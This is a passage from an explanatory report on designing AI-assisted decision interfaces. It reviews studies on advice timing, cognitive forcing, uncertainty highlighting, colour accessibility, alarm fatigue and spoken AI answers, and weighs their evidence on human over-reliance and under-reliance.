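The first term is the chance that the first person and the AI are both right. The other two are the chances that only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%. That makes 165 right answers in 200 cases, three more than with either of the two hypothetical advice interfaces in the previous section.

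The second person would have to judge 76 of the 200 cases, which is a lot of extra work for three more right answers. The gain also depends on the two people making different mistakes. If the second person always made the same mistakes as the first, accuracy would fall back to 70%, because every disagreement would end with the human answer. Real colleagues make some of the same mistakes, since they tend to find the same cases hard.

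### Advice on request

Showing advice only when users press a button should reduce the AI's influence, because users can work alone whenever they feel able to. This doesn't work if they press the button almost every time.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose these questions because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. The table shows how often participants declined when no money depended on their answers.

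| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, stored answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, with a confidence rating after each answer | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | On request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Unasked | 35% | 1% |

The third and fourth experiments had the same design, except that participants in the third pressed a button to see the advice, while in the fourth it appeared automatically. This change made almost no difference to how often people said "I don't know". Participants in the third experiment asked for advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, so most of them saw nearly as much advice as if it had appeared automatically. They answered correctly slightly more often than participants in the fourth (11% compared with 7%), but the two experiments had different participants, so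 the button may not have caused the difference.

In the pooled results of the experiments with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Some participants must therefore have given up an answer they would have got right. In the second experiment, however, average confidence was higher with AI (75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100) than without it (29.6).

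The researchers also tried paying participants ten cents for each right answer, deducting ten for each wrong one and giving nothing for declining. When advice appeared unasked, payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14% and the share of declined questions from 1% to 7%. Paid participants without AI declined 39% of the time. In the third experiment, payment reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. People can hold back when a mistake costs them money, but with ten cents at stake, those shown unasked advice still declined far less often than those without AI.

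Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the questions. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on films has good reason to expect a right answer, and the newer models the researchers checked were often right on five of the six questions. The experiments show that people readily swap "I don't know" for a wrong answer, but they don't measure how much harm an ordinary assistant does. When an AI is usually right, fewer "I don't know" answers would mostly be an improvement, and nobody has yet tested whether people give them up to the same degree with such an AI.

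If a decision allows for "uncertain" or "refer to a colleague", that option needs to stay as visible and as easy to choose after the advice appears as it was before. Auditors should count how often people choose it with and without the AI, because recording only right and wrong answers won't reveal a change in its use.

### When cognitive forcing works

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested two of these modes as forms of cognitive forcing. Its 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and, for each one, had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

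Some participants worked without AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and one version also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs, in which participants had to request the advice, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient to remove.

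| Condition | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Explained advice at once | 8% | 56% |
| Explained advice with forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people did much better on those questions with no AI. Accuracy over all questions did not change. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that when the advice was correct, participants were right about 72% of the time if it was shown at once and about 67% with forcing. By this rough calculation, forcing reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, much as judging first did for the veterinary radiologists.

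The researchers found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so the experiment gives designers no reason to prefer the 30-second wait, which takes the most time. Participants rated the forcing interfaces as more complex than the plain ones. Those who trusted and liked their interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is another reason not to judge an interface by a questionnaire.

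Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, though the second increase could be due to chance. For naming the ingredient alone, the gains were 21 and 17 percentage points, respectively, so the difference between the groups depends heavily on which score is used.

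*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a later trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, found no benefit from forcing. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the trial, that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

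One group had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. Neely reports that this did not improve their performance, and that in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI first. Every piece of advice in that block was wrong, so this is where judging first should have helped most. (It also means that every right answer went against the AI. Physicians in both groups resisted it more than half the time.)

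The 13-point gap may be chance, since the two groups had only 48 physicians between them and the commentary gives no margin of error. Chance would explain why judging first looked harmful, but not why it showed no benefit. Starting with an AI that was 90% reliable may have made the physicians slow to notice its decline, but both groups had that experience.

A more likely explanation is that cognitive forcing makes people look at a case but does not make them better at judging it, though this is an inference from comparing the two designs. An online worker can finish sooner by accepting a suggestion without studying the photograph. Having to pause or give a first answer makes them study it, and they may then see, for example, a heap of rice that the AI has missed. A physician classifying a heart sound probably listens to it in either mode, so the extra step adds little, and she may still be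 unsure after listening. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sound and the visual cues, so a first judgement could easily rest on the misleading one.

Judging first would then make things worse if physicians stuck to their first answers as firmly as the veterinary radiologists did, because they would be less likely to change a wrong answer as well as a right one after seeing the AI's advice. Physicians who saw wrong advice immediately had not yet committed to an answer, and an odd suggestion may even have made some of them listen again.

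Researchers could test this explanation by first measuring how often physicians classify each heart sound correctly without AI. If the explanation is right, judging before seeing the advice should protect physicians from wrong advice on sounds they usually classify correctly alone, and should have no effect or cause harm on the rest. Until someone runs that test, a designer should measure how accurate users are without AI before adding a step that makes them judge first.

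### Ranked lists and preselected defaults

Showing users several possible answers instead of a single recommendation may still steer them toward the first one. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's top two answers. On some very hard reasoning and science questions, the right answer was often the AI's second suggestion. From a qualitative reading of selected questions, the researchers suspect that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second. But the first suggestion was also the one the AI ranked highest, so people may have had good reason to prefer it. Showing the two answers in random order to some users would separate the effect of position from the effect of the AI's ranking.

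The same analysis suggests that a list saves time and helps users catch errors when they can recognise the right answer on sight, but may do neither when every entry looks plausible. An AI's hint improved people's answers when it made checking the right answer easier than finding fault with their first one. For instance, some questions depended on a detail in a long text, which people missed on a first reading but found quickly once they had a hint about what to look for. A nearly correct hint could also help if people could easily correct it.

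A preselected default goes further, because the user accepts it by doing nothing. In the experiment with veterinary radiologists, the form started every finding at "no". Radiologists had to change the form to agree with a red triangle but could ignore one by leaving the form alone. Both groups used the same form, so the experiment cannot measure the default's effect. If the form had started with the AI's answers, a radiologist could have accepted all 33 without looking at any. The record would also look the same whether or not she had checked the X-ray, so an auditor would have more trouble tracing errors. A designer who wants the speed of a default can at least log whether the user opened the image and for how long.

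### Evidence without a verdict

In the other modes, the user eventually sees an answer and has to decide whether the case supports it. Holmberg and colleagues call this backward reasoning and warn that it can introduce bias. They describe an alternative, evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against several hypotheses and recommends none of them. A radiologist might see which features of a shadow suggest a cyst and which suggest a tumour, and would have to weigh them herself. Advice that describes the case without giving an instruction is somewhere between evaluative AI and a verdict.

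When the screen shows no verdict, users have no AI answer to anchor on or copy. They can still be misled, because the AI generates the evidence without their input and may leave out the feature that matters. A radiologist who reads a list of five points for a cyst and one for a tumour may also just count them, and the list then works as a verdict. The "reflection machine" that Holmberg and colleagues describe asks users questions about their reasoning, such as what would count against it. It avoids both problems because it gives no analysis.

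The case for these designs is still mostly theoretical. Holmberg and colleagues make a conceptual argument but report no experiment, and Benk and Miller's interface, which gave no recommendation, slowed participants down without making them significantly more accurate. Removing the verdict also has a drawback when the AI is better than its users, because they can no longer simply take its answer.

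### Which mode suits which task

The choice depends on how accurate users are alone, how easily they can check an answer, and how much time they should spend on each case. The table gives a reasonable starting point, but designers should test it with planted errors before relying on it.

| Mode | Where it fits best | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | Frequent or urgent decisions where the AI is clearly better than the user and mistakes are easy to reverse | Users follow more wrong advice, especially when they are not looking closely |
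| Own judgement first | Experts who are often right alone and whose mistakes differ from the AI's | Users ignore more right advice, and hard cases may need a second person |
| Advice on request | Users who can tell when they need help | Many will ask every time, and those who don't will miss the AI's warnings |
| Ranked list | Problems where the right answer is easy to recognise once someone names it | The first entry may draw attention away from the others |
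| Preselected default | Routine entries that someone can correct later | Users can accept a mistake by doing nothing |
| Evidence without a verdict | Rare, serious decisions with several plausible answers and time to weigh them | Decisions take longer, and users lose some of the benefit of a very accurate AI |

Holmberg and colleagues accept that a high degree of automation can help when stakes are low or time is short. A pilot with an engine on fire should not have to wait 30 seconds for advice, even if the wait would reduce anchoring.

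Designers can also combine modes within one task. A pathologist can estimate a tumour cell percentage by eye in seconds, so asking for her estimate before showing the AI's would add little time. The laboratory can proceed if both estimates fall on the same side of 25%, and otherwise send the sample to a colleague who has seen neither. The colleague would review only samples where the disagreement could change what happens to the patient, but this process would not catch samples that the pathologist and the AI both get wrong.

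## Choosing colours and highlighting

Sending a disputed sample to a colleague takes up the colleague's time. A less time-consuming way to get a second look is to highlight the parts of the AI's answer most likely to be wrong, so that the user checks those first. Designers usually do this with colour, which affects users in three ways.

- It draws attention. A single red number in a black paragraph stands out whatever the red means.
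- It carries a learned meaning. People know red as danger and green as safety from traffic lights and warning signs. But designers use red inconsistently. On the dog X-rays, a red triangle marked a finding that the AI was fairly confident about, while in chatbot answers red often marks the words with the lowest confidence.
- It cuts a continuous score into categories. An AI's confidence can be anything from 0% to 100%, but a design with two colours shows only two levels.

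### Where the colour changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible token a probability. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) used these probabilities to colour the measurements in an LLM's answers. A measurement was red if its probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. For a figure such as 47.2, the colour depended only on the probability of the "47", not the decimal.

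Under this rule, the figure for a car's cargo space is red if its score is 49% and green if its score is 51%, although the two scores are practically the same. A score of 99% is also green. If the scores matched how often the figures were right, 100 figures at 51% and 100 at 99% would include about 50 errors in total, yet all 200 would look equally safe. More shades would soften the jump at 50%, but users would have to tell them apart and remember what each one meant.

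A sensible boundary depends on what mistakes cost. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making whenever:

chance that the figure is right < 1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of a missed error)

If a check takes one minute and a missed error wastes 20 minutes, users should check every figure with a score below 95%. A boundary at 50% makes sense only if a missed error is just twice as bad as having to check, which is unlikely for someone buying a car. Both boundaries also depend on the score being the actual chance that the figure is right, and a token's probability often isn't.

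### Red marks on a car's measurements

Spatharioti and colleagues first tested how well people chose without highlighting. They asked 90 people recruited online to imagine running a delivery service and choose between two SUVs, five times. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used a search tool built on the language model GPT-3.5.

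On the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate (92% with ordinary search and 95% with the LLM), and the LLM users took about half as long. For one car in the fifth pair, the LLM tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the space with the seats down. On this pair, accuracy was 93% with ordinary search and 47% with the LLM.

Of the 51 LLM users, 30 asked a single question about the fifth pair and accepted the answer, which was wrong for 23 of them. Nobody who saw a wrong figure asked about it again. LLM users also rated their results at least as reliable as ordinary search users rated theirs.

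The second experiment added colour. Another 120 people used an LLM tool to compare three pairs of SUVs, and the tool was likely to get the third pair wrong.

| Highlighting | Accuracy on the third pair |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red on low-confidence figures | 53% |
| Red on low-confidence figures, green on the rest | 58% |

Both kinds of highlighting were clearly better than none. The gap between 53% and 58% amounts to about two people in groups of around 40, so it is no evidence that green helped.

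The red marks worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants whose first question asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question about the third pair, compared with 2 of 19 without it. On the second pair, where the LLM was right, 5 of 24 with highlighting and 2 of 19 without it did so. People with highlighting therefore did most of their extra checking on the third pair, where it was needed.

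The researchers arranged the task so that errors tended to be red. They gave the LLM the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the third pair. That first answer was often wrong and marked as low-confidence, and anyone who asked again would get the right figures. An ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake, or make it with high confidence, so that it appears in green. The highlighting experiment also used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and newer models may not assign low probabilities to their errors as often. Even in these favourable conditions, more than 40% of the people with highlighting chose the wrong car.

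### Marking code that programmers will need to change

Highlighting is much less useful when the marks miss the errors. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct three pieces of Python code written by Codex, an OpenAI model, with up to ten minutes for each. One piece had no highlighting. In another, the researchers highlighted tokens that Codex had given a low probability. In the third, they highlighted tokens that a programmer would probably edit. To predict these edits, they had other programmers correct the same code and marked whatever at least four out of six had changed. Both methods marked about the same amount of code across the three tasks.

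| | No highlighting | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests that the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers worked faster when the code they were likely to edit was highlighted than when low-probability tokens were. They were also faster than with no highlighting, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the differences in accuracy.

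Highlighting improbable tokens failed because an improbable token isn't always a mistake. A variable can have many good names, so each name has a low probability, and the highlighting often fell on correct code. It also missed real errors, such as a function name that didn't match the instructions. The same kind of score may have worked better for the SUVs because a car's cargo space had only one right value, so a low probability was more likely to mean that the model was guessing.

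Highlighting tokens had little effect unless they were worth changing. When tokens likely to be edited were highlighted, programmers left 35% of them unchanged, compared with 54% when they weren't highlighted. For improbable tokens, the figures were 74% and 77%.

The marks for likely edits were close to an answer key because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a product could instead learn from records of programmers' edits to other code. Its marks would probably be less accurate, so the experiment shows the effect of good marks but not whether a product can produce them.

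### Marking doubtful claims in an LLM's answer

Uncertainty is harder to mark in ordinary prose than in code or measurements, because a sentence can be true even if its wording is improbable, and fluent wording can be false. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied this problem with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared LLM answers, half of which were wrong. In one version, every word had a red background, which was darker for less probable words.

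People who saw the red shading agreed with the AI in 73% of cases, compared with 67% for people who saw plain text. They agreed more often both when the AI was right (89% compared with 83%) and when it was wrong (57% compared with 52%). Both groups were about 65% accurate. The shading seems to have made people readier to accept the AI's answer, although it was supposed to make them more careful. Explanations similarly lowered the evidence threshold in Benk and Miller's word puzzles.

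Villavicencio and colleagues describe the shading as a source of "local reassurance". It may reassure people because most words in a fluent answer are probable, so a few dark words in a pale paragraph make the rest look sound. The experiment did not test this explanation. Two other groups saw the AI's uncertainty as a single bar or as a diagram of its reasoning, and neither group agreed with the AI more than people who saw plain text did. But those versions also calculated the uncertainty differently, so colour may not explain the difference.

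Highlighting can also show support instead of doubt. *HoT* (2025) describes answers in which highlights connect the LLM's reasoning to facts in the user's question. People took nearly 25% less time to judge whether these answers were correct, but the highlights also tended to make them believe wrong answers. A highlighted fact may be copied accurately from the question even if the arithmetic that follows is wrong.

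*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers. Testers should therefore plant errors in both highlighted and unhighlighted text, and count how many correct claims users reject because of the highlighting.

### Green text and unmarked text

Green is risky because it can suggest that somebody has checked a claim, when it only shows a high score. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, and one took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to. She saw labels and percentages, but a green background could easily give the same impression.

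In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested the effect of adding green in an experiment with 4,927 Americans. Some answers had orange highlighting on low-confidence text only, and others also had green on high-confidence text. Both versions lowered people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, but the drop was smaller with green. The experiment did not measure whether people ended up with correct beliefs, so the lost trust could be healthy caution or under-reliance. People who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the answers, whereas the SUV buyers asked more questions. This may be because the SUV buyers had to pick the right car, while Li and Aral's participants only had to rate what they read.

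Even without green, users may take unmarked text as verified. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual phrases, warns of this. In some methods, a model answers the same question several times, and a claim is treated as doubtful if the answers vary. A false claim that the model repeats every time gets a low uncertainty score, so the model's most confident mistakes stay unmarked. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, describe a similar risk in medicine: a doctor may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe. They offer no data, but the breast-screening readers behaved this way when they looked less at unmarked cancers.

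Vasconcelos's experiment gives mixed evidence on whether highlighting leads programmers to neglect unmarked code. In one task, deleting the single highlighted character was enough to pass the tests but left a mistake in a rare case. Three of the nine programmers who saw the highlight submitted code with the mistake, compared with two of the 11 without highlighting, and those three submitted somewhat sooner. These numbers are too small to show over-reliance. Over all three tasks, a rough calculation from the paper's averages suggests that programmers left about 87% of the other tokens unchanged whether or not the likely edits were highlighted, so they do not seem to have neglected the unmarked code.

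Whether marks reduce errors depends on how much the user would have checked without them. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and the interface marks 60 of the wrong claims and 90 of the right ones. A user who checks only the marked claims makes 150 checks and misses 40 errors. If they used to check a random half of the claims, they made 500 checks and missed about 50 errors, so the marks help them. An editor who used to check every claim missed none, but now misses 40 errors if she trusts the unmarked claims.

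A designer can reduce this risk by stating on screen that no mark means "not checked", and by using green only for claims that somebody has confirmed. But a short note may not change what people do. The students in Skitka's study made just as many errors when the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

### Too many marks

A designer who follows the cost formula may end up marking everything below 95%, but users ignore marks when there are too many. One programmer who used the version that highlighted improbable tokens recalled a highlight every two or three lines and said "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Some people who saw red shading on medical answers also called it "visual noise", although others found that it guided their attention. That interface had a slider for hiding the fainter marks. A slider gives users some control, but someone in a hurry could use it to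 hide an important mark.

People's preferences are a poor guide to how much to highlight. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people most liked the design that coloured every phrase in the answer. However, they rated the designs without using them to make decisions, and the researchers wrote the factuality scores by hand, so they controlled how accurate the colours were.

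The problem can get worse as the AI improves. In the example with 1,000 claims, 60 of the 150 marks, or 40%, pointed to real errors. If a better AI got only 10 claims wrong and the interface marked errors and correct claims at the same rates, it would mark 6 errors and 99 correct claims. Only about one mark in 18 would point to a real error, and users could reasonably stop checking them. Designers should therefore reset the boundary whenever the model changes, using the share of marks that point to real errors.

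### Users who cannot tell red from green

About one in 12 men of northern European descent, and far fewer women, have some form of red–green colour blindness. One design in the SUV experiment gave only the doubtful figures a coloured background, which a colour-blind user can still see. The other made every figure either red or green, so only hue separated them, and a colour-blind user could miss the warning if the two shades were similarly bright. Adding green had no proven benefit in that experiment, so a designer has little reason to take that risk.

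The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard for accessible websites, prohibit using colour as the only visual means of conveying information. A doubtful figure could also have a wavy underline, a warning symbol or the words "check this". Screen-reading software can also read the words aloud to blind users. Viewing the screen in greyscale quickly reveals marks that depend on hue, though a proper test should include colour-blind people.

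Researchers could also use an underline to test how much colour itself contributes. They could give one group a plain underline and another the same underline in red, with identical answers and planted errors. Neither Spatharioti and colleagues nor Villavicencio and colleagues made this comparison. Li and Aral came closer, but when they added green they also added more marks. A trial that gave physicians colours together with accuracy figures can't separate the effects of the two either. The rise from 26% to 53% in the SUV experiment may therefore be due in large part to red as a sign of danger, or any visible mark on the same figures might have worked as well.

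## Choosing alerts, sounds and voice

Control rooms use alarms because a sound reaches people whichever way they are facing, while a red mark only warns someone who is looking at it. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes how the sound breaks an operator's concentration on other visual tasks, and the operator then looks for a flashing light that marks where the trouble is. An alarm about something trivial breaks their concentration just as much, so designers have to consider what each alarm will interrupt.

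### Responding to alerts and trusting silence

An alert system affects behaviour both when it sounds and when it stays silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer calls responding to the alert "compliance" and taking silence as a sign that nothing is wrong "reliance". This is narrower than the "reliance" in over-reliance, which covers following any kind of wrong advice. The distinction grew out of an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which people made poor use of a warning system whether or not its information was valid.

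Complying with an alert and relying on its silence lead to different errors. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire alarm makes a commission error. A pilot who stops checking for carburettor ice because the ice warning is silent makes an omission error if the sensor has failed.

*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours these terms because they describe only observable behaviour and leave open whether trust or something else explains it. Testers can therefore count both behaviours, provided they plant false alerts as well as problems that set off no alert. If they counted only responses to alerts, they would miss cases like that of the pilot with the iced-up carburettor.

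### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a hospital system monitors 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have a dangerous problem. If it detects 90% of the problems and gives a false alarm for 5% of the other patients, it will raise 90 true alerts and 495 false ones.

share of alerts that are true = 90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The system is far more accurate when it gives no alert. Of the 9,415 patients without an alert, only ten have the problem, so the system is right about 99.9% of them. A nurse who learns from experience will come to doubt the alerts and trust the system when it is silent. Both habits match the system's accuracy, but they can lead her to dismiss one of the 90 true alerts or overlook one of the ten patients the system missed.

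The share of alerts that are true depends on how common the problem is. If one patient in 1,000 had it, fewer than 2% of alerts would be true. In a laboratory test where half the cases have the problem, about 95% would be true. Participants in such a test have good reason to respond to alerts that they might ignore at work.

An alert that raises the chance of a problem from 1% to 15% is still useful. Nurses who looked into every alert would make 6.5 checks for each problem they found. That is worthwhile whenever missing a problem is worse than making 6.5 checks, as it would be for most dangerous conditions.

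### Crying wolf and alarm fatigue

Designers usually accept many false alarms on purpose. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, in which the alarm sounds at the slightest deviation so that the system misses few critical events. Frequent false alarms can reduce operators' trust, and operators then respond more slowly and less often. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. In hospitals, where staff may face alerts all day, the usual name is alarm fatigue or alert fatigue.

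The clearest figures on how often people override alerts come from drug alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the healthcare system, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* also gives override rates above 90% for medication alerts. It warns that overriding can become a habit, leading clinicians to overlook true alerts that could have prevented harm.

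A high override rate doesn't prove that this has happened. In the hospital example, someone who investigated every alert and never made a mistake would still override 85% of them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that clinicians also have good reasons to override duplicates and known exceptions. It recommends also monitoring response times, the reasons for overrides and patients' later safety. Dismissing a long message within half a second is better evidence of habit than any override rate.

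There is less evidence that the number of alerts causes the fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. But the study relied partly on nurses' own reports and compared different nurses at a single point in time. A ward with sicker patients would probably have both more alerts and more tired nurses.

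A survey of clinicians' alert fatigue could give an ineffective system a good score, because staff who don't rely on its alerts may not report fatigue. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician said that staff did not rely on their hospital's ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

Experiments with drivers have produced conflicting results on how much false alarms matter. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings from both the more reliable and the less reliable system. The paper cites some simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which compliance hardly changed. In one of them, false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. These drivers complied less with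 warnings and also relied less on the system, a combination that may be safer on the road.

### What fewer alerts cost

The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence before the alert sounds, but this removes some true alerts as well as false ones. If the system's scores follow the bell curves used to calculate d′, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% lowers detection from 90% to about 73%. The table shows the effect on the same 10,000 patients and includes a graded design that keeps every alert but separates strong alerts from weak ones.

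| Design | Alerts | Share that are true | Problems without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 585 | 15% | 10 of 100 |
| High threshold | 172 | 42% | 27 of 100 |
| Graded | 172 strong, 413 weak | 42% of strong, 4% of weak | 10 of 100 |

The high threshold misses 17 more problems, but it may still help more patients if staff respond to a larger share of its alerts. If nurses checked a random half of the low-threshold alerts, they would make about 293 checks and find 45 problems. With the high threshold, they could find as many by checking 62% of the alerts, or about 107. But nurses don't choose at random, and if they can tell which alerts matter, the low threshold does better than this comparison suggests.

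*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a larger cut at one academic medical centre. Staff had been receiving an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily. But about four of the original 48 alerts were clinically significant, and higher acceptance doesn't show that the redesigned system kept them.

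Hospitals could also remove the alerts that clinicians tend to override. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a machine learning method, developed by Lee and colleagues, that predicted overrides with 91–96% accuracy. But where clinicians override 90% of alerts, a program that predicted an override every time would be 90% accurate. A model trained on overrides will also class an important warning as safe to remove if clinicians routinely dismiss it. Hospitals could ask physicians to choose the alerts instead, but physicians disagree about which ones a hospital can safely drop.

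### Grading alerts and interrupting less

A graded alert shows the user how likely a problem is, for example with a soft chime for weak evidence and an alarm for strong evidence. In the hospital example, a nurse could answer the 172 strong alerts immediately and look through the weak ones when she had time. But only about one weak alert in 24 would be true. If she learned to ignore them, she would miss the same 17 problems that the high threshold misses. Even if she read them, the delay could harm some patients.

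The evidence for tiered alerts is thin. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that they have proved feasible in single-hospital studies, but feasibility does not establish that staff miss fewer problems.

Designers also need to keep likelihood separate from severity. A 4% chance of a fatal drug reaction deserves an interruption more than a 42% chance of a mild rash. An interface could interrupt only when the harm would be severe and put everything else in a list. Clinicians could then focus on the severe cases, but some clinicians would never open the list, and they would miss any severe case that the system had wrongly rated as mild. Auditors can measure how often this happens by planting a few serious problems among the low-priority entries.

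Another proposal is to make clinicians justify overriding a high-severity alert. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, but it also makes refusing the alert more work, and a clinician in a hurry may type a meaningless reason.

Better timing might reduce overrides without removing any alerts. The clinicians interviewed about alert fatigue said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. One suggested a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back, so that doctors wouldn't have to keep the tests in mind. For drivers, an early warning gives more time to react, but *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that the danger is then more likely to disappear before the driver meets it, which makes the warning look false.

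Nearly all of this evidence comes from vehicles, control rooms and drug alerts, where most warnings follow fixed rules. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that monitors for fraud or sepsis, but people may respond to it differently. A pharmacist can learn that one rule always flags a harmless pair of drugs, but an AI model's false alarms may have no pattern she can learn, and an update may change them. Override rates for rule-based alerts can't show how much this difference matters, and they are even less informative about an LLM assistant that chooses when to interrupt.

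### Advice that users hear

Many AI systems now speak their answers aloud, which makes the answers harder to check. A listener has to take in the words in order, at the speed of the voice, while a reader can skip to the figure she needs, put two answers side by side and return to a sentence that seemed odd. A listener comparing three drugs on four features has to hold 12 facts in memory. If she forgets one, she has to replay the answer or ask again, and an LLM may word its second answer differently. Speech also can't use colour to mark a doubtful claim, so the system has to put the doubt into words.

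In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice fewer errors when they listen. In two experiments, 1,222 people rated the credibility of short answers to general questions. Some watched videos of an Alexa speaker reading the answers aloud, some watched a chatbot type them, and others read the same words on a static encyclopedia page. Half of the answers contained errors, including contradictions that people could spot without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf so as not to be noticed.

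In both experiments, listeners were worse at telling accurate answers from faulty ones than people who read the static page. In the first experiment, people who read typed answers did better than listeners and about as well as those who read the static page. In the second, they did about as well as listeners and worse than those who read the static page. Participants generally considered encyclopedias more trustworthy than voice assistants, but they found the same text more credible when Alexa spoke it.

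Anderl and colleagues suggest that readers benefit because they can reread, and that a conversation leads people to assume the other party is trying to be truthful. Their data leave room for doubt about both. Listeners reported as much mental effort as readers and found the answers harder to follow, which would normally make information less credible. A further study could test the rereading explanation by showing another group each sentence only for as long as it takes to say it. If that group missed as many errors as the listeners, the loss of rereading would probably explain the difference. Participants also watched someone else's exchange, whereas a real user can interrupt and ask a question.

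Conversation can also make people more critical. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, asked people to imagine choosing a restaurant, and withheld its hygiene grade from some of them. The missing grade lowered people's opinion of the restaurant more if they learned about it through a conversation than if they saw an ordinary listing, and they were more likely to remember that the grade was missing. This happened with a recorded phone call, a written chat that unfolded on screen and a written script, so it does not depend on sound.

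The two sets of results are compatible, because a conversation may make a wrong answer more believable and an unanswered question more obvious. A spoken assistant could therefore say aloud what it could not check, such as a drug missing from its database. Nobody in either set of experiments had to act on the information, so the effect on real decisions could be smaller.

### Human-like voices and the word "I"

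The largest of these experiments, reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions. Everyone saw the answers as text, and some also heard a synthetic voice read them. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

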